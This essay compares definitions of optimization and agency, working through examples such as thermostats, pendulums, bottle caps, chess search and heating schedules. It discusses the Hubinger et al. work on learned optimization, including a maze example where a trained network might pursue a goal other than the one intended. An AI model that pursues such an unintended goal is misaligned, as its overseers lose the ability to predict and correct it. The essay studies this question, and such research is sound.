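A thermostat that controls both heating and cooling can start from any of the same 400 temperature steps. If it keeps the room within a band one degree wide, 10 of those steps are on target. For the pendulum, dividing the angle into 360 parts and the speed into 100 gives 36,000 cells, and the target is the one where the pendulum is at rest at the bottom. A robot that solves a Rubik's cube can start from any of about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions, one of which is the solved cube.

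The fourth system is a metal bar cooling in a room that stays at one temperature. If we treat the bar as 1,000 small cells, each of which can have any of 100 temperatures, there are 100¹⁰⁰⁰ possible temperature patterns. Whichever pattern the bar starts from, every cell ends at room temperature.

| System | Starting states | Target states | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 400 | 10 | 5.3 |
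| Damped pendulum | 36,000 | 1 | 15.1 |
| Cube-solving robot | 4.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1 | 65 |
| Metal bar | 100¹⁰⁰⁰ | 1 | about 6,640 |

The grids are illustrative, and other choices would give other numbers, but the order is what matters here. By raw size, the bar ranks first by a wide margin, and the pendulum ranks above the thermostat. If bits measured agency, the cooling metal bar would be the best example of an agent in the table.

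A coarser grid does not help much, because each cell of the bar contributes about 6.6 bits. Ten cells are enough to put the bar ahead of the cube-solving robot, and one cell puts it ahead of the thermostat. The score mostly reflects how many separate parts the system has, and the parts of a bar need no coordination to reach the target.

Flint's robustness measure would not reverse the order either if it simply counted the ways someone can disturb a system. If someone heated any of the bar's 1,000 cells, the bar would still cool. Sawing off a piece would not stop the rest from cooling, but cutting the wrong wire would stop the robot.

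### What counts as a state

The bar's score comes partly from a poor choice of configuration space, but the scores of all the systems in the table depend on this choice. Suppose an engineer gives the thermostat a kilobyte of spare memory, which it clears to zero every second. The memory can start in any of 2⁸¹⁹² states and always ends in the same one, so the thermostat gains 8,192 bits and scores higher than the bar, even though it controls the room no better than before. Anyone can inflate a basin this way by adding dummy dimensions, which are extra variables that always return to zero.

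Flint insists on real physical systems, which rules out variables that exist only on paper but not the spare memory, since it is part of the device. Another reply is to choose the simplest description that still predicts what the system does, which would leave the memory out. But two people may disagree about which description is simplest, particularly if one is interested in the room and the other in the electronics.

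The idea of a "smaller" target has a similar weakness. *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space*, a post that builds on Flint's idea, argues that size is the wrong notion when there are infinitely many states. There are as many numbers between 1.4 and 1.5 as there are positive numbers, so an algorithm that narrows its guess from all positive numbers to that interval has not reached a set with fewer numbers in it. The post proposes comparing probabilities instead, and notes that people who picture a large basin and a small target usually assume that all states are equally likely.

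That assumption depends on which quantity we use to describe the states. Suppose a bob can move at any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second and the target is any speed below 1. If all speeds are equally likely, the target is a tenth of the range, which is worth 3.3 bits. Kinetic energy is proportional to the square of the speed, so if all energies are equally likely instead, the same target is a hundredth of the range, which is worth 6.6 bits.

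Altair accepts this dependence and treats the probabilities as what someone expected beforehand. Mission control will be surprised to find its probes gathering in a few places if it knows nothing about the planet's surface, but if it has a map of the craters, it will expect this, and the probes' behaviour will score few bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several proposed measures, similarly starts from a default distribution, which can describe what someone believes will happen if they do nothing. On this approach, a pendulum scores 15.1 bits for a person who has never seen one and close to none for a person who knows about friction. The measure then works, but it can no longer be used to rank systems by how much they can correct.

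A related trick is to choose the target after the fact. *Defining optimization*, a page by the agent theory research group Dovetail, describes the worry that any sequence of events could count as optimization for exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky's essay contains a reasonable reply. If someone tosses a coin 30 times and claims that a hidden mind wanted that exact result, stating what the mind wanted takes 30 bits, as many as listing the tosses. A goal explains something only if stating it takes fewer bits than listing the outcomes it predicts. "The bottom of the valley" and "room temperature" both pass this test easily, so the reply rules out contrived targets but doesn't otherwise make the standard for optimization stricter.

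### Systems drifting towards equilibrium

The bar is one of many systems that even themselves out. Ink spreads through water and hot coffee cools, from a huge range of starting conditions and despite a good deal of stirring. These are effects of the second law of thermodynamics, by which the entropy of a closed system, roughly its disorder, does not decrease. A definition of optimization that includes reaching equilibrium would therefore cover almost every physical system.

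Flint's largest case is the universe, which is heading toward a thin and nearly uniform gas. He argues that nearly all possible arrangements of matter already look like that, so the target set is almost as large as the basin, and the universe is at most an extremely weak optimizing system.

The same reply would lower the bar's score, but only by changing what is counted. The table counts patterns of temperature, and only one of these is uniform. If we instead count the ways the individual atoms can share out the energy, nearly all of them give an even temperature in a bar isolated from its surroundings, so the bar would score low for reaching one.

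But if we count the bar's states by its atoms, we should count the builders' states the same way. As the builders work, they turn food into waste heat, and the air, walls and bodies in the chamber end up with more possible arrangements than they had at the start. By this count, the sealed chamber moves towards a larger set of states, as does every other closed system in which entropy rises, so none of Flint's examples would qualify.

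Flint recognises that his systems eventually run down, and suggests either assuming an outside source of power or judging them only up to some finite time. He does not think the problem is serious, since nobody describing a thermostat adds a warning about the end of the universe. These changes solve that problem, but they don't settle whether to count starting states by atoms or by temperatures.

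A better answer is to measure only part of the system. Yudkowsky imagines a switch that determines whether the world is saved, and a person who does not know which way it is set. Forcing the switch into the right position removes one bit of uncertainty, which the second law requires to go somewhere else, perhaps as a little waste heat. The heat doesn't matter to the person, who cares about the switch. Daniel C and Ebtekar (2025), in *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, divide the world into an agent, the thing it is trying to optimize, and the rest of the environment. The agent can make the thing more orderly as long as total entropy does not fall, and one way to do this is to release waste heat into the environment.

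This explains how building a house is compatible with the second law, and much the same explanation applies to a damped pendulum. The bob's possible motions narrow from 36,000 cells to one while the bearing warms slightly. The cooling bar also loses its pattern of hot and cold by passing heat to the room. If we look at only one part of a system and ignore the waste heat, Flint's examples still qualify, but so do the systems that his reply about the universe was meant to demote.

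### Bottle caps and livers

The bottle cap example began as an objection to a different kind of definition, under which a system optimizes something to the extent that there is more of it than there would be if the system were missing or did something random. A bottle without a cap will eventually lose its water, so this definition makes the cap an optimizer of water staying in bottles. Filan, who credits the example to Abram Demski in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), thinks the cap is just a rigid object designed by someone who wanted the water to stay in.

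Filan's second example, his liver, is harder to dismiss as too simple. If it failed, he would be unable to work and his bank balance would fall. It is hard to imagine anything else the liver could do that would make him much richer, yet it would be absurd to say it is optimizing his bank balance.

Flint has a good answer to the ordinary bottle cap, which is that escaped water has no tendency to go back. He thinks the question about the liver is badly posed. A person trying to earn money is part of an optimizing system, and the liver is a necessary part of that system, but asking whether the liver is "the optimizer" is like asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting.

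Slightly different bottle caps meet the definition. A cap with a one-way valve that lets water vapour into the bottle but not out would gradually collect the vapour from a sealed room. The molecules could start anywhere in the room and would end up in a much smaller space. Even an ordinary plastic cap springs back to its original shape after a gentle squeeze, so it qualifies as a system that optimizes its own shape.

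Filan later found that the definition he was attacking also excludes some real optimizers. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* describes optimizers that make no difference to the result, adapting cases from a philosophical debate about whether people can be responsible for actions they could not have avoided. A rough example is a house with two thermostats, where the second takes over whenever the first fails. Removing the first would not change the temperature, even though it controls the temperature every day. Flint avoids this problem too, because he looks at what the whole system does and never has to imagine it with a part removed.

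One reader of Filan's first essay suggested a comparison that supports Flint. A superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms, determined to stay on its bottle, would defeat people trying to remove it. An ordinary cap also keeps the water in, but it stays on only if nobody twists it, so it can handle fewer circumstances.

This seems right as a comparison between caps. The two caps, like the ball with and without its robot, share a target, and one succeeds wherever the other does. But it doesn't help compare either cap with a cooling bar. Filan concluded that a definition should be based on the algorithm inside a system, so that someone could tell whether a program was an optimizer before running it. In a later review of the essay, he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had produced such a definition.

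### Accepting the pendulum as an optimizer

Dovetail's page on the subject says that most attempts to define optimization will include any system with an attractor. Others find this result embarrassing, but Dovetail accepts it and counts such systems as optimizers, if rather boring ones. Agents are then a more interesting class of optimizer. Altair starts with optimization in general, including balls that roll into basins, because he expects agents to be easier to understand once researchers agree about it.

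Flint similarly treats goal-directed agents as a subset of optimizing systems. His tree is an optimizing system but not a goal-directed agent, while a robot moving a ball to a set place is both. On this reading, the bar's 6,640 bits are not a problem, because they were never meant to measure agency.

But if we accept this reply, the size of the basin no longer explains agency. If a pendulum and a chess program are both optimizers, something other than being an optimizer must make the chess program an agent. The reviewer who called the definition a standard attractor made this complaint, saying that Flint distinguishes agents from other optimizing systems without explaining how they differ.

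The reviewer suggests that agency is optimization plus learning. An agent can steer many worlds towards its goal without knowing in advance which one it is in. A ball cannot do this, because it reaches the bottom of a valley only where the ground slopes the right way. A new robot vacuum cleaner can clean a flat its makers never saw, because it finds out where the walls are. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Altair suggests that a process that succeeds in a wide enough range of worlds would have to build a model of the world it is in and use it to choose its actions, and he lists this as something to prove.

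If the conjecture is true, the range of conditions a system can handle would be evidence of agency after all, provided we count only kinds of world that each require a different response. A bar with a thousand hot cells would not score highly, because every cell requires the same response, which is to pass heat to whatever is cooler.

### Changing the target

Flint's third measure, retargetability, distinguishes the pendulum from the thermostat better than size does, because only the thermostat has a dial. In an electronic thermostat, a new setting changes only a few bits of memory. Putting a lamp next to the sensor would also change the temperature the room settles at. The cooling bar has no dial, but changing the temperature of the whole room would change the bar's final temperature.

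The dial matters more here than the sensor does. Suppose a motor applies a constant torque τ to the pivot of a pendulum, and a knob sets how strong it is. As long as τ is less than mgl, the bob can rest where gravity balances the motor:

sin θ = τ ÷ mgl

A torque of 0.87 mgl, for example, holds the pendulum at about 60 degrees. With enough friction, the bob settles at the chosen angle after a push. This pendulum is retargetable even though it measures nothing, so retargetability cannot be the same as feedback.

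The measure is less useful for separating a thermostat from an agent, because both can take new targets and only the range differs. A thermostat with 41 settings offers 5.4 bits of choice. A robot that can put a vase on any square centimetre of a floor measuring 5 metres by 4 has 200,000 possible targets, or 17.6 bits. The measure therefore ranks the robot above the thermostat, as expected, but it ranks a motorised telescope above both. A telescope turned by two motors, each with a simple feedback controller and 32,000 settings, can point in about a billion directions, which is nearly 30 bits. Each controller works like a thermostat, except that it corrects an angle instead of a temperature, and few people would call the telescope more of an agent than the robot.

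Counting targets has the same problem as counting starting states, because a finer dial increases the number without changing how the device works. The telescope's controllers apply the same rule to every target, changing only a number in it. But to move the vase to the far side of a closed door, the robot must first put the vase down and open the door, steps it wouldn't need to reach a table in the same room.

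## Agents as systems that compare options internally

A robot that must open a door before it can deliver a vase needs a way to find that sequence of steps. It could consider several sequences, predict the result of each, and carry out the best one. Under one influential definition, whether a system pursues a goal depends on whether it makes this kind of internal comparison.

### The internal-search definition

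*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) examines whether training a neural network could produce a network with a goal of its own. It defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches a set of candidates for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented within the system. The candidates can be outputs, plans, strategies or policies (rules for what to do in each situation). A route planner is an optimizer because it estimates how long different routes would take and picks the fastest. The procedure that trains a neural network is also an optimizer because it looks for network settings that produce fewer errors.

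The bottle cap does not qualify, because nothing inside it searches. Its designer did the searching, by considering different ways to hold water in. Hubinger and colleagues therefore distinguish a system's purpose, the job that some optimizer shaped it for, from its goal, what the system itself searches for. A bottle cap has a purpose but no goal, and the same is generally true of a network that labels photographs, even though its training involved a great deal of search.

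An electronic thermostat comes closer because it stores its set point in memory and so represents its target explicitly. But it compares temperatures rather than actions, so it does not qualify either.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow took the opposite approach in 1943, looking only at inputs and outputs and ignoring internal structure. Hubinger and colleagues point out that an observer who considers only behaviour can assign an objective to anything, even a brick, which perfectly achieves the objective of doing whatever it does.

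In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger gave a more practical reason for looking inside a network. A network that searches for ways to achieve an objective and one that follows rules of thumb could behave identically throughout training and then differently in a new situation. Training behaviour can also be consistent with more than one goal. Hubinger imagines training a network on small mazes with a green arrow at the end of each. If someone then puts it in a larger maze with the arrow somewhere in the middle, it might go to the end or to the arrow.

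### How a chess program searches

A chess program is a clear example of a system that meets the definition. Before playing, it lists possible moves and replies, which form a branching tree of positions. It gives each position at the end of a branch, called a leaf, a score that estimates how good the position is, for instance by adding up the value of the remaining pieces.

The program then passes the scores back towards the start. Wherever it is the opponent's turn, it takes the lowest score, because it assumes the opponent will choose the reply that hurts it most. Wherever it is its own turn, it takes the highest. At the top of the tree, it plays the move with the best score. In a very small case, White might have three moves to consider and Black two replies to each, with scores in pawns from White's side:

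| White's move | Score after Black's first reply | Score after Black's second reply | Score passed back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a rook | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| Capture a knight | −6 | +3 | −6 |
| Push a pawn | 0 | +5 | 0 |

Capturing the knight looks attractive only if Black overlooks the reply that wins White's queen. Pushing the pawn could gain five pawns' worth of material, but only if Black plays badly, so the program moves the rook instead.

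Real trees are much larger. A player typically has about 35 legal moves, so looking ahead three moves by each side gives 35⁶, or about 1.8 billion, lines of play. Programs therefore use alpha-beta pruning to skip lines that cannot affect their choice. Once a program finds a reply that makes the move it is examining no better than an earlier one, it drops the new move without checking the other replies.

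In the table, a program that examines the rook move first can drop the knight capture once it scores a leaf at −6, and the pawn push once it scores a leaf at 0, so it scores four leaves instead of six. If it examines the capture first, then the pawn push and then the rook move, it has to score all six.

The order matters even more in a full search. *Alpha Beta*, a reference article for chess programmers, gives the number of leaves when the program always examines the best move first. For an even depth n and b moves at each turn, it is

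2 × b^(n/2) − 1

With 35 moves and six half-moves, this comes to 85,749 leaves, about twice the square root of 1.8 billion. Lecture slides by Sturtevant (2013) give b^(3n/4) for an average ordering, or about 8.9 million leaves. With the worst ordering, the program examines all 1.8 billion. Perfect ordering lets a program search about twice as deep with the same computation, but no program can guarantee it, because a program that could always identify the best move first would not need to search.

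### When search is worth the cost

Hubinger and colleagues note that a few simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a trained network would gain nothing by searching. They suggest that search is useful when a system faces many situations that each need a different response, and illustrate this with a small model.

Suppose a training process can supply P bits of optimization in total, where each bit halves the range of policies still under consideration. The system will face N situations, each requiring a completely different policy. Training can divide its effort among all the situations, or it can spend f(x) bits on building a system that does x bits of searching for itself whenever it meets a situation. The optimization applied to each situation is then

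(P − f(x)) ÷ N + x

Only the work done in training is divided by N, because the system's own search deals with one situation at a time. Suppose P is 10,000 bits, and training a system to do 10 bits of search takes 4,000 of them. With 10 situations, training alone supplies 1,000 bits for each, while the searching system gets only 610. With 1,000 situations, training alone supplies 10 bits for each, and the searching system gets 16. The two are equal at 400 situations, which is f(x) divided by x, and search is better above that number.

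Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model and say that many of its assumptions are questionable, but it fits the thermostat and the chess program fairly well. A thermostat needs to respond the same way to every cold room, so its designers could work out the rule once. Chess positions are too varied for anyone to prepare an answer to each, though some trained networks play complex games well without built-in search.

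### Selection and control

Abram Demski, who studies the theory of agents, thought the definition left out too much. *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) divides optimization into two kinds. A *selection* process can try many candidates and keep the best. For instance, an algorithm designing a bridge on a computer can test one design after another. A bad design uses some computing time but does not make the next one worse, and only the final choice matters.

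A *control* process gets only one path. Demski's main example is a heat-seeking missile, which reads its sensors, adjusts its fins and reads the sensors again. It cannot fly to the target, measure how close it came and try again. Each adjustment also affects which later ones are possible, since a missile that turns too far may be unable to turn back in time.

An observer can score a selection process by comparing its choice with a candidate picked at random from the set it searched. A controller has no such set, so the observer has to decide which other outcomes were possible. For example, the observer had to supply the 400 room temperatures used earlier to score a thermostat, because the thermostat contains no list of them.

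Many systems combine selection and control. A chess program is a controller during a game, because it cannot take back a move, but it chooses each move by selection. A search can also contain something like a controller. An alpha-beta program cannot recover the time it spends on a bad choice of which move to examine next, so ordering the moves well is a control problem. Selection also produces controllers, such as thermostats through design and plants through natural selection.

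### From a bottle cap to a chess program

Demski arranges five systems in a series to ask when a controller becomes an agent. A bottle cap is at the bottom because it has no real sensors or moving parts and does its job very predictably.

An ordinary thermostat represents its target in one place, but Demski points out that a more complicated device of the same kind might not. It could have many sensors connected to many corrections, with no single part that stores the goal.

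He describes plants as very complex thermostats of this sort. A plant achieves complicated goals in a complicated environment, although nothing in it obviously represents those goals. Hubinger and colleagues would group plants with the bottle cap, because they see plants as following rules that evolution has already chosen.

A guided missile may also have a simple world model, an internal structure that predicts what follows from possible actions. It can track its target and steer toward it. Demski expects it calculates its course from fixed formulas, though he says he is not sure about actual missiles. If so, it represents its objective and its surroundings but has no goal by the internal-search definition, because it never compares alternatives.

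The chess program, last in the series, is an optimizer by both standards. Demski agrees that a controller with a search inside it is clearly agent-like, but he thinks systems become agent-like before this stage, because earlier ones already have much of what people associate with agents. The plant pursues complicated ends, and the missile uses a model of its surroundings to reach an objective. He suggests that someone might devise a measure of "control power" that would give a bottle cap a very low score and a complicated network of feedback loops a high one, even if the network did no searching.

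One commenter on the post doubted that controllers without search could become very capable. A formula might be enough to guide a missile to a fixed target, but a missile that had to find a good target itself and evade countermeasures would probably need to compare options. Demski agreed that this was unclear, partly because nobody had defined "search" precisely enough to test the claim. The exchange concerns how capable a system can become without search, not whether a simpler missile is already somewhat agent-like.

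### Kinds of system or kinds of analysis

Demski tried several ways to define the boundary between selection and control exactly, and found exceptions to each. For example, selection processes often get better feedback than controllers because they can test a candidate before committing to it. But a chess program cannot measure exactly how good a move is, and a thermostat with a perfect sensor would still be a controller.

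Another possible distinction is that a controller's choices change what it can do later. This fails for a gambler choosing among slot machines whose odds never change, which Demski still considers control because the gambler keeps the winnings or losses from every pull. He also considered whether only the final result matters in selection, while results along the way matter in control. His counterexample is natural selection, which he regards as selection even though it operates continuously on living things.

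He ended by suggesting that selection and control might be kinds of analysis instead of kinds of object. An analyst can treat a chess program as a controller when asking how it performs against a human opponent, and as a selection process when studying how it examines the game tree. An engineer can even describe a thermostat as if it chose the action with the smallest expected error, although it makes no such comparison internally.

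One of Hubinger's co-authors endorsed this suggestion in the comments. He said the 2019 paper concentrated on selection because he expected a system that searches to keep choosing things that score well on its objective even when given very unfamiliar input, whereas a controller might stop working. He had little confidence in this argument, and added that a definition based purely on behaviour would be better, because behaviour does the damage, but that he and his co-authors had not been able to find one.

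The suggestion helps explain why people disagree about mixed cases, but the thermostat and the chess program still differ. Both can be described in terms of options, but a programmer could find the list of moves in the chess program's memory and nothing comparable in the thermostat.

### Choosing distant goals and steering towards near ones

In *On Goal-Models*, Richard Ngo (2026) uses Demski's distinction to describe how people pursue goals. Ngo doubts that intelligent agents generally score every possible outcome. An architect with a vision of a great cathedral can keep moving the design closer to that ideal, even if they can't say how much worse each alternative would be. Likewise, a rocket locked on to a target checks whether it is on course and corrects any error, without calculating how bad it would be to miss in each direction.

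Ngo thinks that this kind of steering works best close to a goal, so people select their distant goals before steering towards nearer ones. A chief executive mostly tries to keep a company on a steady upward path. A secondary-school student who hopes to run a large company one day is too far from that goal to steer towards it, and must first choose among plans by how likely each is to succeed. A dancer steers while performing, but earlier had to choose a piece to learn and, before that, a career.

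A commenter objected that the student and the dancer are both cases of control in Demski's sense, because each can carry out only one choice. A dancer who learned six dances, performed them all for a coach and kept the one the coach liked best would be closer to selection. The commenter's distinction depends on how much someone has to rely on a model of the world. Inferring a competition judge's taste from the coach's requires only a little modeling, whereas choosing which dance to learn requires predicting things such as one's own future skill.

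The objection is right that the student can pursue only one career, but it is less convincing about plans. The student can imagine several careers and compare them before choosing, just as a chess program examines many moves before playing one. Demski counts game-tree search as selection even though its estimates are imperfect. By that standard, the student's deliberation is selection, and pursuing the chosen career is control.

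Ngo then questions whether selection comes first. The student needs a standard for judging plans, and Ngo suggests that it comes from trying to maintain an identity, such as being a successful or good person. People then adjust their choices, and sometimes ignore evidence, to keep that identity. If this is right, a person compares plans inside a larger process that works more like a thermostat. Ngo presents this idea as tentative and gives no experiment to support it.

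### Optimizing without comparing candidates

The internal-search definition depends on what counts as searching. A program that tests a list of numbers one by one clearly searches. It is less clear whether the program in Flint's essay that finds the square root of two does, because it holds only one guess at a time and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce the error. The same question arises for gradient descent, which works the same way and trains most neural networks. In the discussion of *Optimisation* (2026), a post about processes that work by selection or by prediction, one commenter argued that gradient descent is not selection, because it has no pool of candidates and rejects nothing. Another replied that it can be seen as selecting among all the small steps it could take next.

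A solver that uses algebra leaves even less to compare. A commenter on Demski's post described a program that differentiates a function and solves directly for the point where the slope is zero. Given

f(x) = 3x² − 12x + 20

the program finds the slope, 6x − 12, sets it to zero and returns x = 2, where f(x) is 8. This is the lowest value the function has anywhere. The program represents its objective explicitly and finds the best of infinitely many numbers, but it never tries a second candidate or even a first one.

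The solver can handle functions of this kind that nobody has seen before, whereas a bottle cap cannot take on a new objective. This difference weakens a possible defence of the definition, which is that the solver resembles the bottle cap because mathematicians did the searching earlier, when they worked out the method. Counting the solver's algebra as search would keep the solver within the definition, but might also admit thermostats.

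A heat pump shows how serious that risk is. Suppose each kilowatt of heating warms a room by half a degree over the next ten minutes, each kilowatt of cooling does the reverse, and the walls lose no heat. If the room is at temperature T and the target is 20 °C, the pump should choose the power u that makes the squared error as small as possible:

(T + 0.5u − 20)²

Setting the slope to zero gives u = 2(20 − T), which is the standard feedback rule with a strength of 2 kilowatts per degree. At 18 °C, it gives 4 kilowatts of heating. A pump that solved the equation every ten minutes would do the same thing as one that applied the rule. A third pump could predict the result of each whole-kilowatt setting from 5 kilowatts of cooling to 5 of heating, and it would also choose 4 kilowatts of heating. Only the third pump clearly meets the internal-search definition.

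### Comparing three options

A system that hardly anyone would call an agent can also search. Suppose a simpler heater has settings of 0, 2 and 4 kilowatts and the same effect on the room. Before each ten-minute period, its program predicts the temperature each setting would produce and picks the setting whose prediction is closest to 20 °C. When the room is at 18 °C, the predictions are 18, 19 and 20 °C, so it chooses 4 kilowatts.

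This program has a list of candidates, an explicit objective and a search, so it meets the definition of an optimizer. An electrician could replace it with a fixed rule that supplied 4 kilowatts below 18.5 °C, 2 kilowatts from there to 19.5 °C, and nothing above that. The heater would behave the same at every temperature, except perhaps at the two boundaries, where two power levels tie. It is hard to see why removing the search would turn an agent into a mere device.

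Hubinger and colleagues were defining optimizers, not agents, and they acknowledge that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective. Their definition does not seem to work as a test of agency even if it requires a system to compare more candidates than the heater does. A program that picks the cheapest of a million flights makes far more comparisons than the heater, but it does the same simple job as a program that picks the cheapest of three.

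The co-author expects searching systems to cope better with unfamiliar conditions, which is a better reason to care about search. The heat pumps allow a small test of this. Suppose someone installs a stronger unit, so that each kilowatt changes the temperature by a full degree. The pump with the fixed rule still supplies 4 kilowatts at 18 °C, which takes the room to 22 °C. It then cools the room back to 18 °C and repeats the cycle indefinitely. The searching pump does the same if it still predicts half a degree per kilowatt. With the correct figure, it chooses 2 kilowatts and reaches 20 °C, as does the pump that solves the equation without comparing options.

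## Planning ahead and models of the world

Each kilowatt of heating brought a cold room closer to 20 °C, so the heat pumps needed only a rule that always reduced the error. The robot with the vase can't rely on such a rule, because putting the vase down brings it no closer to the table. This suggests that the shape of the space a system has to cross may matter more than its size. On this view, agents can reach goals that a system would never reach by reducing its error at every step.

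### Feedback as search

In *PCT and Beyond*, a chapter on building robots that communicate, Moore (2016) argues that an agent could work backwards from the result it wanted to the action that would produce it if it knew exactly what each of its actions did. But a small error in its knowledge, or an unexpected disturbance, would spoil the result. Feedback requires less knowledge, because the agent only has to judge whether the result matches its intention and adjust if it doesn't.

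A heater with adjustable power works this way. The error is measured in degrees and the setting in kilowatts, and a reading of 18 °C does not show how many kilowatts the room needs. The controller changes the power, reads the temperature and changes the power again. Its designer only has to build in the fact that more power makes the room warmer. Moore concludes that negative feedback is an iterative search for the action whose result best matches the intention.

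He contrasts this with a lecturer who wants to light one part of an unfamiliar room and finds a panel of unmarked switches. Pressing the wrong switch gives no hint about which one to try next, so the lecturer can only try them at random. With 12 switches, this takes six or seven attempts on average. After that, the lecturer can remember the right switch and no longer needs to search.

The heater's controller searches in Moore's sense, because it tries one setting after another on the room itself. Hubinger and colleagues would not call this search, since the controller never compares two settings before acting. Moore notes that engineers call the same process optimisation, so part of the disagreement is about vocabulary.

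According to Moore, feedback works as a search only if the agent can observe the effects of its actions and there is a single optimum. We can think of error as the height of a landscape. If the landscape is a single bowl, walking downhill leads to the bottom from anywhere, but if it has many hollows, a walker who only goes downhill will get stuck in the nearest one. To avoid this, an agent has to predict the effects of its possible actions and search among those predictions before acting. It also has to do this when it can't see the results of its actions or can't wait for them.

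Moore equates this kind of prediction and search with planning. He also thinks any control loop, however simple, could include it, so planning need not happen only at the highest level of a mind.

### Swinging up a pendulum

A pendulum with a weak motor is a good test of this view. The goal is now to get the bob upright, 180 degrees from the bottom. Suppose the bob weighs 1 kilogram, the rod is 1 metre long, and the motor can apply at most 3 newton-metres. Gravity applies up to 9.81 newton-metres, so the motor cannot simply lift the bob to the top. If it pushes steadily in one direction, friction eventually brings the bob to rest where the two torques balance:

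sin θ = 3 ÷ 9.81, so θ ≈ 18°

The motor is already pushing as hard as it can, and the bob is still 162 degrees from upright. To get the bob higher, the motor first has to let it move away from the goal, falling back through the bottom and swinging out on the other side, like a child on a swing.

Without friction, three pushes are enough. The first takes the bob to 36 degrees, past the balance point, because the bob is still moving when it gets there. The motor then reverses and drives the bob down through the bottom and up to 79 degrees on the other side. A third push, in the original direction, can carry it over the top.

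This looks like a task that needs planning, since a system that always reduced the angle to the top would stay stuck at 18 degrees. But Tedrake gives a feedback rule that succeeds without any search. It corrects the pendulum's energy instead of its angle. At rest at the bottom, the pendulum has an energy of −mgl, and at rest at the top it has +mgl, so the motor has to add 2mgl, or 19.6 joules. It adds energy whenever it pushes in the direction the bob is already moving. The rule is

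u = −kθ'(E − mgl)

Here u is the motor's torque, E is the current energy, and k is a positive number that sets the strength of the response. While the pendulum has too little energy, the bracket is negative and the motor pushes with the motion. If the pendulum has too much, the motor pushes against the motion. Without friction, energy changes at the rate uθ', so the energy error changes at the rate

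−kθ'²(E − mgl)

This always has the opposite sign to the error, so the error shrinks whenever the bob moves. With a large k and a 3 newton-metre limit, the rule produces almost exactly the three pushes described above:

| Moment | Angle from upright | Energy still needed |
|---|---|---|
| At the bottom, before the first push | 180° | 19.6 J |
| End of the first push | 144° | 17.7 J |
| Passing the bottom | 180° | 15.8 J |
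| End of the second push | 101° | 11.7 J |
| Passing the bottom again | 180° | 7.6 J |
| At the top | 0° | 0 J |

As a pendulum is swung upright, its angle from upright repeatedly falls and rises, but the energy it still needs never rises. Whether a movement counts as a detour or as steady progress can therefore depend on the coordinates used to measure it.

The rule has two weaknesses. If the bob is still at the bottom, its speed is zero, so the torque is also zero and somebody has to nudge it. Near the top, a small disturbance can send the bob all the way round again, so Tedrake switches to a separate controller for balancing. Otherwise the rule is very tolerant of mistakes. It works even if the engineer has the wrong mass for the bob, and Tedrake says it takes a lot of work to find an optimization-based algorithm that is as insensitive to such errors.

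The controller is also hardly more complicated than the one that made the motorised pendulum imitate friction with a torque of −bθ'. It replaces the constant b with k(E − mgl), which is negative while the energy is too low. If reaching a goal by a detour were enough to make something an agent, this pendulum would be an agent.

### Who finds the right measure

Someone in a maze who always walks in the direction of the exit will soon reach a dead end. But if every square is marked with the number of steps remaining, they can reach the exit by always moving to a lower number. A measure like this exists for any reachable goal in a predictable world, so whether a task requires detours depends on how we measure the distance to the goal.

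But someone has to work out the numbers first. One way is to start at the exit and work backwards, marking its neighbours 1, their unmarked neighbours 2, and so on until every square has a number. This is a search, even though following the numbers afterwards is not. The pendulum's controller used the formula for energy in place of such numbers, and physicists had worked out that formula long before anyone built the controller.

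Tedrake calls the energy rule a "hand-designed" controller based on intuition about this particular system. He adds that solving the pendulum with a general-purpose algorithm requires much of the same reasoning as controlling far more complex machines. The idea about the shape of the space therefore still holds, but in a weaker form. Someone else must supply a thermostat with a measure that always falls on the way to the goal, but a planner can sometimes work one out for itself.

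### A thermostat that plans a day of heating

A thermostat can plan too. Suppose electricity is cheap at night and expensive in the morning, and a thermostat can turn a heater on or off for each half-hour of the day. It has 48 choices to make, so its planning horizon, the number of steps it looks ahead, is 48. The number of possible schedules is

2⁴⁸ ≈ 2.8 × 10¹⁴

That is about 150,000 times the number of lines of play in a chess program's search three moves ahead for each side. The thermostat would need almost nine years to plan one day if it checked a million schedules a second.

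The thermostat doesn't need to check every schedule. The temperature at ten o'clock determines what can happen afterwards, however the room reached it. If two schedules both leave the room at 19 °C at ten, the thermostat can keep the cheaper one and discard the other. *Dynamic programming* uses this fact by starting at the end and working backwards, like the person numbering the maze.

A very small case shows how. Suppose there are four periods, and the heater costs 1 unit to run in each of the first two and 3 units in each of the last two. The room warms by one degree in a period with the heater on and cools by one degree with it off. It starts at 18 °C and must never fall below that. The table gives the lowest possible cost from the start of each period to the end of the fourth:

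| Temperature | From period 1 | From period 2 | From period 3 | From period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 °C | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 19 °C | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 20 °C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The planner fills in the right-hand column first. At 18 °C it must heat, which costs 3, and at any higher temperature it can leave the heater off. It then uses that column to fill in the one before it. For instance, a room at 20 °C at the start of the third period can cool for both remaining periods, so its cost is 0.

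If the room starts at 18 °C, the best plan is to heat twice while electricity is cheap and then let the room cool, which costs 2 units. An ordinary thermostat that heated whenever the room dropped to 18 °C would run the heater in the first and third periods, which would cost 4 units. The planner saves money by heating the room two degrees above the minimum.

For the full day, suppose the thermostat distinguishes 100 temperature levels. It compares two actions at each level in each half-hour, so it needs

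100 × 2 × 48 = 9,600 evaluations

At a million evaluations a second, this search takes about a hundredth of a second. The size of a space doesn't determine how much work it takes to search. The work is small here because so many schedules pass through the same few temperatures. If the walls also stored heat, the thermostat might need to consider 100 wall temperatures for every air temperature, and the work would rise to 960,000 evaluations, although there would still be 2⁴⁸ schedules.

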